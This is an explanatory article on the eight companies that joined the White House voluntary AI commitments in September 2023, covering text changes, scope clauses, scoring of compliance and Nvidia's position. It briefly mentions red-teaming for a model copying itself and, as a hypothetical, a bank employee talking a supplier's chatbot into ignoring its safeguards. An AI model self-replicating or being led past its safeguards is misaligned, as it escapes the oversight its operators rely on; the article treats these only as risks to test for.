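# The eight companies that joined the White House AI commitments in September 2023

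## The July 2023 pledge and the eight firms that joined it

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises that technology companies made to the Biden administration about how they would test, protect and explain their AI systems. Seven companies made the promises on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed a lightly revised version on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on their public record.

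The July firms were known for training their own large AI systems. In May 2023 the president and vice president had met the chief executives of four of them (Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI), which the White House described as "at the forefront of AI innovation". The September firms were more varied. One designs chips, another labels data, and several sell software to other businesses.

### What the July firms promised

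The commitments concern generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code. Most of it is built on foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced that term for "any model that is trained on broad data" and that people can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. One of its examples is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that can do a passable job of many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for if the user describes them in ordinary words. The breadth of the data and the range of tasks are both matters of degree. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on how governments might oversee the strongest models, contrasts language models, which clearly have many uses, with a model that only generates music and has far fewer.

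The July text was aimed at frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, promises that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document's examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2, all from companies that joined in July. No model on the market at the signing met this test, so these promises covered only later models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this left out any system no more capable than GPT-4, and seemingly also narrower systems without GPT-4's breadth. The September text replaced the industry frontier with each company's own most advanced model.

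The White House sorted the eight promises under three headings. Under safety, the companies undertook to:

1. Test their models for dangerous behaviour, using both their own staff and outside experts.
2. Share information about risks with one another and with governments.

Under security, they undertook to:

3. Guard the weights of unreleased models against hackers and insiders.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

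Under trust, they undertook to:

5. Enable people to tell when AI has made a picture, a video or a sound recording.
6. Publish what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate.
7. Give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build advanced AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

The testing in the first promise is called red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or cause harm before someone else does. The July text lists five areas for it: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; help with hacking; the effects of letting a model use tools or control physical equipment; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. The first four mostly presuppose a model with broad and fairly advanced abilities, while bias can appear in much simpler models.

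Under the second promise, companies had to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. Four of the July firms (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) founded the Frontier Model Forum that month. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. No September firm was a member at the end of 2024, according to Wang and colleagues.

The third promise covers model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a stolen copy matters much more than a stolen chatbot password. The companies promised to limit access to unreleased weights to employees whose jobs require it, to keep the weights in a secure environment, and to watch for insider threats as carefully as they do for their most valuable trade secrets. A company may still publish a model's weights for anyone to download. The White House asked only that it do so intentionally and after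 considering the security risks.

Companies could keep the fourth promise either by setting up a new prize, contest or bug bounty (a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws) or by extending a bounty they already ran to cover their AI systems.

The fifth promise names two techniques, provenance data and watermarking. Provenance data is information attached to a file that records how the file was made, including whether AI made it. Watermarking puts a signal into the picture or sound itself. Both must identify the service or model that made the content, but need not identify the user. The company must also offer a tool for checking whether a given item came from its system. The default voice of an AI assistant needs no mark, because listeners can readily recognise it. The promise does not cover text, so a company whose models only generate text has almost nothing to do beyond helping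 with common technical standards.

The sixth promise is the one that obliges companies to publish evidence. For each significant new model within scope, they agreed to release a report covering the safety evaluations they had run, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The last two promises are much looser. The seventh commits companies "generally" to causes including safety research, privacy and the protection of children. The eighth adds support for training students and workers and for helping citizens understand the technology.

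The commitments did not have the force of law. The July text called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep to them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. In their Associated Press report on the announcement, O'Brien and Miller noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

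### The second round, 12 September 2023

On a call with reporters the day before the July announcement, a White House official would not confirm that more companies would join. The official did expect others to see that they had the same obligation, and said the administration would welcome them (NPR, 2023).

Less than eight weeks later, the second group came to Washington. Representatives of the companies met Gina Raimondo, the secretary of commerce, Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, and other senior officials, according to FedScoop's *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks*. Akash Jain, who ran Palantir's business with the US government and attended the meeting, praised open discussion between industry and policymakers as the basis for "enacting safeguards without stopping AI development". Zients said in a statement that the president's instruction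 was to harness the benefits of AI, manage the risks and "move fast – very fast".

In *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies*, Saenz reported that a senior official had partly explained the choice of these eight companies to CNN. The official said the July commitments had come from companies that train large AI systems, while the new round covered a broader range of the industry, including companies that sell to other businesses and companies that do creative work. So the administration knew it was extending the list to a different kind of firm. It changed some of the wording but kept the same eight promises.

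The White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action", meaning an executive order on AI that officials were drafting and bipartisan legislation that the administration hoped to pass. Senators were holding their own meetings on AI that week. The order was running late. Officials had expected to release the first executive actions over the summer, and the official who spoke to CNN claimed "a lot of progress" but gave no date. The administration also presented the pledge as part of its diplomacy. It had consulted 20 other governments about the commitments, including those of Kenya, Chile, Japan and the United Kingdom, and it described them as a complement to the G7's work on AI and to Britain's upcoming safety summit.

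Until the government acted, the pledges rested only on the companies' word. Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* described them as "not legally binding", and the September text contains no penalty for a company that breaks them. Wang and colleagues found no mechanism for monitoring what the companies did or for telling the public about it, which they regard as a key flaw in the design. A company could sign and change nothing, carry out some of the promises and skip others, or do its part in ways that no outsider could verify. They add that a well-meaning company may also fall short, because some measures work only if many firms act together and a voluntary scheme gives the others little reason to do so.

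A different criticism came from Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit research group. She said that technology companies have "outsized resources" and several ways of influencing policymakers, and that officials should not favour their voices over those of civil society. Her remarks appeared in the Deccan Herald's *White House says 8 more companies have pledged to make AI safe*.

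### Where the eight firms stood in the industry

Several companies usually contribute to an AI product. One designs the chips on which models train and run. Another collects and labels the training data, and often tests the resulting models. A third trains the model, and a fourth builds it into an application such as a photo editor or a sales program. These four layers make up the AI supply chain. The July firms joined mainly as makers of models, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent computers to other developers. The September firms came from all four layers.

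The table lists one model or system for each firm, using the names from the list Wang and colleagues drew up for their scoring, without version numbers. They chose each company's flagship model as of 31 December 2024, or a system if the company generally does not build models. The names therefore show what each firm became known for, which is not always what it offered when it signed.

| Firm | Main business in September 2023 | Own generative models? | Flagship at the end of 2024 | Layer |
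|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips for AI and graphics | Yes, beside the chip business | Nemotron (language model) | Chips, models |
| Scale AI | Labelling data and testing models for other developers | Largely not | Donovan (system for military and intelligence planning) | Data, applications |
| Cohere | Language models for businesses | Yes | Command (language model) | Models, applications |
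| Stability AI | Image generators | Yes | Stable Diffusion (image model) | Models |
| IBM | Software, consulting and computers for businesses | Yes | Granite (language model) | Models, applications |
| Adobe | Software for design, photography and video | Yes | Firefly (image model) | Models, applications |
| Salesforce | Software for managing sales and customers | Yes | XGen (language model) | Models, applications |
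| Palantir | Data analysis software for governments and companies | Largely not | AIP (platform for using AI on an organisation's data) | Applications |

Six of the eight firms fit more than one layer. Nvidia makes its money from chips but also trains language models. Scale AI works mostly for other developers but also sells its own product, Donovan. Adobe and Salesforce train models largely to add them to software they already sold. Only Cohere and Stability AI had models as their main business. Cohere's models generate text, while Stability AI's best-known ones generate images.

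Cohere would have objected to being left out of the frontier. *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), its submission to the US Senate in October 2023, called the company "a frontier foundational model developer" and said its models were trained entirely in-house and competed with those of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. However, its customers were organisations, and its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, thought this changed which protections mattered. He said in an Axios interview, *Cohere CEO good regulation will make for better business* (2023), that members of the public may not understand the technology, whereas an organisation that deploys AI has some expertise and needs protection against risks such as a model picking up its confidential data and leaking it. The eight commitments offer little on that point beyond a general promise to advance privacy.

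The September text recognises that companies' responsibilities differ with their part in developing AI, but it gives all eight the same list. Wang and colleagues consider this a mistake. They cite the third promise, since it makes little sense to ask companies that largely do not develop models to protect model weights better. The problem extends beyond weights. Five of the eight promises (testing, weights, flaw reports, marking and public reporting) tie their main duty to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". The other three, on sharing information, research and society's great problems, apply to any signatory but are so general that it is hard to say when a company has broken them.

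Much of the list might therefore not apply to Palantir or Scale AI. The promises could cover the models of a company such as Stability AI, but it has already given away the weights by letting anyone download them. What did a company commit to when it signed promises written for developers of frontier models, if it was not one of them?

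## What changed between the July and September texts

For a company behind the frontier, the main change is to the sentence limiting which models some promises cover. The July text limited its model-specific promises to models stronger than anything on the market. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead uses the company's own best model as the comparison. It also has four smaller changes.

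| Part of the document | July text | September text |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "AI technology" | "generative AI (foundation) model technology" |
| Roles | No mention | Responsibilities differ with a company's role, and risk management with a system's capabilities |
| Scope clause | Models beyond the industry frontier | Models beyond the company's own best |
| Promises 1 and 2 (testing, sharing information) | No qualification | Subject to privacy laws, regulations and contracts |
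| Risk list in promise 1 | All five areas | Areas relevant to the model's capabilities and use |
| Promises 3 to 8 | | Identical wording |

The September text also has no cover page and begins with the list. In July, the White House opened with a statement that companies have "a duty to make sure their products are safe", and that this duty included making the results of their safety assessments public.

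### The smaller edits

The new description of the subject conflates foundation models with generative models, which only partly overlap. Some foundation models sort or score things without generating anything, and some generative models are too narrow to count as foundation models. The change probably has little practical effect, because both scope clauses already restricted the model-specific promises to generative models. It matters mainly for promises with no scope limit, such as research on discrimination. Under the July wording, a company could hardly deny that this research extended to older kinds of AI, such as software that predicts which borrowers will default, but the September wording gives it some room to do so.

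The sentence on roles reads "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles". The text names no roles and assigns no duties to them, such as some for whoever trains a model and others for whoever builds it into a product. The objection by Wang and colleagues that the promises were not tailored to different companies therefore still applies. A company can cite the sentence as a reason for doing less, but the sentence does not specify how much less.

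The qualification about privacy and contracts appears in each of the first two promises. Both texts already described the commitments as consistent with existing laws and regulations, so the main addition is contracts, which matter greatly to companies that sell to other businesses. Suppose a bank discovers that an employee has talked a supplier's chatbot into ignoring its safeguards. Ideally the supplier would warn other developers, but a confidentiality clause in its contract with the bank may forbid that, and under the September text the contract takes precedence. This weakens the commitment only modestly, because even the July text provided only that an industry forum "can facilitate" such sharing and did not oblige a company to pass on any particular discovery.

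In the promise on testing, the same phrase qualifies the sentence in which companies "understand" that red-teaming is essential, not the later sentence in which they commit to doing it. The drafters presumably meant it to limit the testing itself, for instance where testers would need a customer's records.

The July text required significant attention to all five risk areas for every major release within scope. The September text requires it only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible for many products. An image generator is unlikely to copy itself to another computer, so testing for this would mostly waste money. But the company decides what is relevant, and it may have to decide before it knows what the model can do. Testing a model's hacking skills is partly how a developer finds out whether hacking is a relevant risk. The company can probably guess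 safely with a weak model, but a strong one may have capabilities it didn't expect.

The rest of the promises are the same word for word, so gaps that critics had found in the July text remained. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, noted that the July announcement gave no details on how a company should decide whether to let people download its model weights. The announcement also didn't specify how test results should affect the decision to release a model, or whether outside experts would test the final version or an earlier one. The question about weights became more pressing in September, when Stability AI, which already published its weights, signed on to the same wording.

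### The two scope clauses

Both scope clauses apply where commitments "mention particular models". None of the eight commitments names a model, so the phrase must refer to the five that set duties for models or systems "in scope" or "within scope".

In both texts, those duties apply only to generative models that are more powerful "overall" than a benchmark. The July benchmark was the "current industry frontier", and the text named examples. The September text replaces it with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment" and gives no examples.

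Like the July clause, the September clause applied only to future models. The model-specific promises covered only models stronger than the best one a company had when it signed, so they did not cover anything the eight firms were already selling.

Neither text defines power, and neither sets a threshold for the computing used in training or for a benchmark score. The word "overall" suggests a judgement across many abilities, which is difficult when one model writes better code and another handles more languages.

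The September text is harder to apply to companies that make several kinds of model, because it dropped DALL-E 2, the July text's separate benchmark for image generators. A company whose strongest model writes text must now decide whether its new image generator is more powerful "overall" than that model. If it isn't, the company has no duty to mark the pictures as AI-generated, even though pictures are one of the main subjects of the marking promise.

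### Three cases

To see the differences, suppose every model could be scored on a single scale and the best model on the market scored 100.

| Case | July clause | September clause |
|---|---|---|
| A firm whose best model scores 60 releases one that scores 70 | Outside | Inside |
| The firm then releases a smaller model that scores 50 | Outside | Outside |
| A firm sells an application that runs on another company's model | Inside only if that model scores above 100, and perhaps not even then | Unclear |

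**A firm behind the frontier releases its best model yet.** The September text is clearly broader in this case. Under the July clause, the firm would have no testing or public reporting duties until it overtook the leaders, even if it kept improving its models for years. Under the September clause, its new model is covered at 70 and would be covered at 61. Small improvements may still fall outside some of the duties, because the testing promise covers only "major" releases and the reporting promise only "significant" ones. The promise to guard unreleased weights has no such limit.

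Companies often sell a smaller, cheaper and weaker version of their top model, and many more people may use it. Neither the July nor the September clause covers such a version, because both apply only to models more powerful than what came before. That test is a poor guide to how much harm a model could do in use.

For a company in the lead, the September clause can even be narrower than the July one. If the company trains a model that scores 130, keeps it private and releases a version that scores 110, the July clause covers the release because it beats everything else on the market. The September clause doesn't cover it, because that clause compares the release with the best model the company has "produced", whether or not the public can use that model. None of the eight firms was in this position in 2023, but the wording would exempt such a release by a future leader.

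**A firm sells an application built on another company's model.** The July clause depends only on how powerful the model is, not on who made it. If the model scored above 100, the application firm might have had to take reports of flaws in its product and mark any pictures the product made, since those promises cover "systems within scope". But the duty to test covers releases of new models, which the company that built the model would normally make.

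The September clause handles this case badly. If the application firm has never produced a model, it has no baseline for comparison, and the model-specific promises are arguably empty. If it once trained a small model scoring 20, almost any model it licenses is "more powerful", so a literal reading brings the licensed model into scope and the firm has more obligations because it once trained a weak model. The drafters almost certainly didn't intend this, and most readers would assume that the clause means models the signatory makes itself, which leaves a pure application firm with no model in scope.

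The word "current" is ambiguous in all three cases. It could mean current on the day of signing, which sets a fixed threshold, or current when a new model is released, which raises the threshold with each improvement. Suppose the firm whose best model scored 60 at signing releases a model that scores 80 and later one that scores 70. Both new models are in scope if the threshold stays at 60, but only the first is if the threshold has risen to 80 by the time the second is released.

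If the bar rises as soon as a firm finishes a new, more advanced model, the clause would not cover that model, because no model is more powerful than itself. The clause makes sense only if it compares the new model with the firm's previous best. The July text has the same ambiguity, although its list of named models points somewhat towards a fixed bar.

Wang and colleagues avoided most of this problem by judging each company on its flagship model or system at the end of 2024, partly because the September clause refers to a company's "most advanced model". They accepted that other models might also be in scope. Their choice fits either meaning of "current" if the flagship was better than whatever the company had when it signed.

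These boundaries could matter legally even though the pledge was voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of the July text, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, noted that a company that breaks a public promise may face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue unfair and deceptive business practices. A company accused of skipping its safety tests would have an obvious defence if it could argue that the model was never in scope.

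### What a company owes without a model in scope

A firm with no model in scope was still bound by the three general promises, on sharing information, research and society's great problems. Several duties in the other five also had no scope limit. Under the testing promise, every signatory committed to advancing research on red-teaming, on how AI systems reach their decisions and on making them harder to misuse. Under the marking promise, every signatory committed to working with industry peers, "as appropriate", on ways to tell AI-generated pictures and sound from human work.

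These duties are as loose as the three general promises. Nearly all the duties that would change how a company releases a product depend on the scope clause.

The headings are also confusing. The first promise's heading commits companies to red-team "models or systems", which seems to include applications, but the text below it covers only new models within scope. A company could reasonably follow the broader heading. When Salesforce later described its progress, it applied the promises across its AI products and did not mention the scope clause.

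### Who asked for the new wording

The changes attracted little notice. The fact sheet for the second round, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), does not mention them. It describes the testing and reporting promises as covering the companies' AI systems, with no limit on which ones. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), described the new commitments as "mirroring" those of July, and Axios called them "similar". At least one signatory, Cohere, was aware of the changes and referred to the "Updated Voluntary Commitments" in its submission to the Senate that October.

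No public record appears to show who asked for the changes, or whether anyone did. The closest thing to an official reason is the remark to CNN, which Saenz reported, that the second round included a broader range of the industry. Any more detailed explanation is an inference from what the companies and their allies were asking for at the time.

The sentence on roles resembles a position of BSA, a trade association for business software companies whose members included Adobe, IBM and Salesforce. BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, testified to a Senate subcommittee on the afternoon of the signing. Espinel (2023) argued in *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the law should treat companies that develop AI differently from those that deploy it, because they know different things. A developer can describe the data it used for training, but generally can't see what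 happens after a sale. A bank that uses the system to decide loans knows how much human oversight there is and whether customers complain.

The resemblance suggests that BSA's lobbying shaped the September text, but the evidence is weak. Microsoft, which signed in July, was also a BSA member, and BSA had been drawing this distinction since at least March 2023. The same lobbying could therefore have shaped the July text, but evidently didn't.

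IBM had asked for something close to the new limit on the risk list. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in May, Montgomery (2023) proposed "Different Rules for Different Risks", with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. A chatbot that recommends restaurants would face lighter rules than a system that supports decisions on credit or housing. The September text only partly follows this approach. How a company's customers use a model can affect which risks the company tests for, but the model's power still determines whether the company has to test it. A model that helps landlords choose tenants does not have to be tested if its maker already has a more powerful one.

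The protection for contracts suits companies such as Cohere, whose customers worry about leaks of confidential data. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Axios after the signing that the group at the White House "really cares about protecting that". He did not claim to have influenced the wording.

It is also possible that officials rewrote the scope clause unprompted. Under the July clause, a company well behind GPT-4 could have signed in September and taken on almost no specific obligations, which would have made the second round look insubstantial. The new clause fits this explanation because it commits most companies behind the frontier to more, which company lobbyists would have had little reason to request. The other four edits narrow the promises or make them more flexible, so they look more like industry's work.

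## How the firms' conduct was scored

The September text does not make clear how much a company behind the frontier must do, but outsiders can still compare the companies' conduct with the promises. Early checks did not cover the September firms. A year after the July pledge, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* discussed only July firms, and *MIT Technology Review* questioned only the original seven. The scoring study by Wang and colleagues covers all 16 signatories, so it can be used to compare the July and September firms.

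### From promises to points

Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no test based on a phrase from the pledge. The promise to guard model weights, for example, has three indicators, covering secure storage, insider threats and staff access. The promise on flaw reports has two, and the one on public reporting has seven. A company's score is the percentage of the 30 indicators it met, so each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points.

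The scorers accepted only what a company had itself published by 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company would control its own score. They first gathered blog posts, technical reports and product policies. Then, for every company and indicator, they ran a query through Perplexity, an AI search service, and read the pages it returned.

The query covered what the company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than eight months before the September firms signed. A point therefore shows that a company did something the pledge describes, but not that the pledge caused it. Some of the credited work may have been under way before the company signed.

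Two of the four authors independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The authors call this substantial agreement, which seems generous. The team awarded points in 53% of cases, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. One main source of disagreement was how the promises applied to each company. That problem is probably worst for the September firms, since several were in businesses the drafters hadn't had in mind.

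### What a zero means, and what a point means

A zero means that the scorers found either no public evidence or evidence that fell short of their criteria. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point because it didn't show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, since only the sixth promise, on public reporting, obliges a company to publish anything. A firm could guard its weights perfectly and score zero because it told nobody. It might have good reason to stay quiet, since a detailed account of its defences would help an attacker. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

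A zero on the sixth promise counts most heavily against a company, and the September firms did fairly well on its easy parts. All eight described what their flagship could do and listed prohibited uses. None got the point for publishing safety evaluations, which five of the seven July firms earned. Wang and colleagues wanted evaluations of severe risks. They rejected Cohere's results because they covered toxicity and bias but not weapons or child safety, and Nvidia's because they didn't cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both companies had published some evaluation results, so it would be unfair to summarize their record as "no safety evaluations".

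The scorers seem to have held the September firms to the wrong text on one indicator, which measures which risks a company tests for. It quotes the July wording, which covers all five risk areas, instead of the September wording, which covers only the relevant ones. All eight September firms scored zero on this indicator, but so did every July firm except OpenAI and Anthropic, so the mistake has little effect on the comparison.

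The points should be read as cautiously as the zeros, because on the vaguest promises the scorers credited any constructive step, even if the company was doing the opposite elsewhere. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, had made a similar complaint about the firms that joined in July. He told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. He said the commitment on reporting flaws was worded so loosely that a bug bounty that excludes many problems with models "arguably complies".

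Transformer also reported that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for including them, citing a 2023 document from OpenAI itself, and a company's own account can be more flattering than an outsider's. The two accounts conflict unless they describe different programmes or the terms changed in between. If the point is wrong, the July firms' average falls by only half a percentage point.

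### The scores

The July firms averaged 69.0%. The September firms averaged 44.6% according to the paper, but the company scores in its text average 42.9%. The longer version of the paper has a grid with all 480 scores, where two of the eight firms have more points than in the text.

| Firm | Score in the text | Points in the grid, out of 30 | Points given automatically | Result without the automatic points |
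|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 53.3% | 16 | 4 | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | 15 | 4 | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Salesforce | 50.0% | 15 | 4 | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Palantir | 36.7% | 14 | 7 | 7 of 23 (30%) |
| Cohere | 43.4% | 13 | 4 | 9 of 26 (35%) |
| Scale AI | 36.7% | 12 | 4 | 8 of 26 (31%) |
| Adobe | 36.7% | 11 | 0 | 11 of 30 (37%) |
| Stability AI | 36.7% | 11 | 0 | 11 of 30 (37%) |

The larger discrepancy concerns Palantir. In the grid, it gets all three points for guarding model weights because, as far as the scorers know, it does not develop frontier models, but in the text it is one of 11 companies that score zero on that promise. Its listed score of 36.7% excludes those three points. The paper also gives two averages for the weights promise across all 16 companies, 17% and 22.9%, and they differ only in whether Palantir gets the points. The scorers most likely changed their minds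 about Palantir and updated only some of the figures.

Scale AI's score is one point higher in the grid than in the written justification. The extra point is for sharing information with other companies. Scale AI gets no credit for this in the justification because its partnerships are commercial.

The grid reproduces the printed average of 44.6%, so it is the better basis for comparing the two groups. On either count, IBM scored highest of the eight but well below Amazon and Meta, which tied for fifth among the seven July firms at 66.7%. Inflection, at 36.7%, was the only July firm to score lower than those two.

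Grouping the grid by promise shows where the two groups differ:

| Promise | Indicators | July firms | September firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | 3 | 57% | 21% |
| 2. Sharing information | 4 | 75% | 38% |
| 3. Guarding weights | 3 | 38% | 13% |
| 4. Flaw reports | 2 | 71% | 6% |
| 5. Marking AI content | 4 | 100% | 97% |
| 6. Public reporting | 7 | 76% | 61% |
| 7. Research on harms | 4 | 71% | 41% |
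| 8. Society's great problems | 3 | 43% | 33% |

The September firms' 13% score for protecting model weights comes entirely from points that Palantir received automatically. None of the eight published evidence that met any of the three indicators.

The widest gap is on flaw reports, where Adobe earned the only point among the eight. This is hard to blame on a mismatch between the promise and the business, because any company that sells software can invite outsiders to report its faults. The scoring was harsh on Adobe, though, because extending its existing bounty to its AI systems was enough to keep the promise. Adobe got half marks because the scorers treated new and extended bounties as separate indicators. Amazon, Google and Meta lost a point in the same way.

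### Why the July firms scored higher

The near-perfect scores for marking AI content come mostly from a rule that gave all four points to any company whose flagship produces neither pictures nor sound. Six of the eight September firms got full marks this way. Of the other two, Adobe earned all four points and Stability AI earned three.

Leaving an indicator out would have been better than awarding the point to a company the duty can't apply to, though there is a case for not penalising that company. One of the four indicators arguably did apply to every company, because the pledge to work with industry peers on telling AI content from human work has no scope limit. The scorers also looked only at flagship models, so a company whose flagship model produced text would get the points even if it also sold an image generator.

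Without the automatic points, the September average falls to about 37%. The July average falls only to 67%, because only two July firms, Anthropic and Inflection, got all four automatic points, and Amazon got one. Among the eight September firms, Adobe and Stability AI move from last in the grid to ahead of Cohere, Scale AI and Palantir.

Wang and colleagues gave each of the Frontier Model Forum's six members two points for belonging: one for sharing information with other companies, and one for taking part in a forum that shares information on risks. A few other companies earned these points by different routes, but no September firm earned both. Removing the two indicators narrows the score gap between the groups from 24 percentage points to 22, so most of the gap has other causes.

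Wang and colleagues considered whether the July firms' extra time to publish explained the difference in scores. Those firms had less than eight weeks more than the September firms, and both groups had over 15 months before the cut-off. The researchers think it more likely that the July firms' business practices better matched the commitments.

Inflection's score partly supports them. The company signed in July, never joined the Forum, and scored 36.7%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI. Without its four automatic points it has 7 of 26, or 27%, which is lower than any September firm. Signing early didn't guarantee a high score. But Inflection had built its own large models and a public chatbot, so in 2023 its business looked more like OpenAI's than Salesforce's. Its size may matter more, since Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have large policy and security departments that can produce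 the documents the scorers were looking for.

The data can't separate these explanations because, apart from Inflection, the July firms and the Forum's members are the same six companies, which are also the best known for frontier models. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the scores, since IBM and Nvidia are both very large and neither scored close to the Forum's members. With so few companies, one can reasonably conclude only that the type of business probably matters more than the date of signing.

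### Should every company make the same promises?

Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments for particular companies or layers of the supply chain, and stating which companies belong to each layer. They take as their model the commitments on image-based sexual abuse that the White House announced in September 2024. Meta and Microsoft took on different duties in those commitments because they run different platforms through which such images spread.

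When a promise doesn't fit a company, a pass or a fail is meaningless, and the public learns nothing from it. The scores for guarding model weights are a good example. Palantir has the best result of all 16 companies, ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, because it was judged to have no frontier weights to guard. Scale AI, which was also scored on a system because it generally doesn't build models, got zero. If it had been treated like Palantir, it would have had 15 points instead of 12, level with Nvidia and Salesforce.

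The paper concedes that uniform promises "could have future-facing utility". A company that builds applications today may train its own models in two years, and a promise to protect model weights would already cover them. Six of the eight September firms already worked in more than one layer of the AI stack. A single list also makes companies easier to compare and is harder to bargain down, since a company negotiating its own commitments would presumably ask to drop the expensive ones. Most of the edits in the September text narrowed the promises, which suggests that this concern is realistic.

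These are good reasons for having one document, but one document can set different duties for different roles. The White House could have written separate duties for companies that train models, supply data or tests, or sell applications, and had every company sign all of them. A firm that moved into a new role would then take on its duties without a fresh negotiation. The September text's sentence on roles fell well short of this.

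Tailoring the commitments to application firms would not have raised most of the low scores. The September firms did badly on testing and flaw reports, and some version of both duties makes sense for a company that builds on someone else's model. An application can leak a customer's data or give dangerous advice even if the underlying model passed its developer's tests. A tailored list would probably have kept those two promises and made them more specific, which would have made a zero harder to explain.

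## Nvidia: a chipmaker signs promises about models

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which much of the industry trains and runs its AI models. It also made language and image models in 2023, and the promises could apply to those. The September text never mentions chips, and none of its eight promises concerns who may buy them, how many a customer may have or what a customer may train on them.

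### Which promises reach the chip business

| Promise | Nvidia's chips | Nvidia's models and software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Only a general duty to advance safety research | New models in scope |
| 2. Sharing information | Loosely, with no duty to disclose customers | Loosely |
| 3. Guarding weights | No, since customers guard their own weights | Unreleased weights of models in scope |
| 4. Flaw reports | No | Systems in scope |
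| 5. Marking AI content | Only a general duty to work on common standards | Picture, video and sound generators in scope |
| 6. Public reporting | No | Significant new models in scope |
| 7. Research on harms | Loosely | Loosely |
| 8. Society's great problems | Loosely, and free computing could count | Loosely |

A chipmaker can contribute to the loosely worded promises, but those promises don't limit its sales. For example, Nvidia contributed to the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme that gives researchers access to computing. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this under information sharing, because they found no sign that Nvidia had given officials non-public information about risks. They credited its partnerships on medical diagnosis and climate modelling under the eighth promise.

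Policymakers were already discussing rules for computing when Nvidia signed. That day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate subcommittee that AI law should cover three layers: the most powerful models, high-risk applications, and the data centres where both run (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023). He also suggested "know your customer" rules like those for banks, so that companies would know who was using their AI services.

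Such rules would fit cloud companies better than Nvidia. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, pointed out that most AI companies rent their computing power, so a chipmaker may not know who ends up using its chips. Nvidia could still have promised to check its direct customers. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, came close to this at the hearing when he said Nvidia tried to sell to people who would use its technology "for good commercial purposes and not to suppress others". The document Nvidia signed that day contains nothing similar.

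### Dally's testimony

Dally (2023), in *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, called the commitments "a solid start". Nvidia gave little other explanation for joining. Its blog post that day, Finkle's *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington’s Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*, mostly repeated the White House's account of what the commitments were for.

Another witness, Boston University law professor Woodrow Hartzog, argued that ethical principles were a poor substitute for laws, because industry had no incentive "to leave money on the table for the good of society". The pledge didn't test whether Nvidia would give up money, since none of its commitments would reduce the company's chip sales.

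Dally agreed with the drafters that the most capable future models needed special care. They might have unexpected abilities that were hard to detect, so developers shouldn't release them until they were safe and reliable. But he included only models that "vastly exceed" the capabilities of anything then available. He excluded ChatGPT, Bard, Ernie and Llama because developers and millions of users had already explored what those could do. His definition was even narrower than the July scope clause, and it left out everything Nvidia had made.

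He was much less worried about people losing control of AI. He called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction, not reality", because people decide what a model's outputs connect to. A model that answers questions about flying can't take over an aircraft it isn't connected to. Dally said a person should stand between the model's output and its effect in any task that could cause serious harm.

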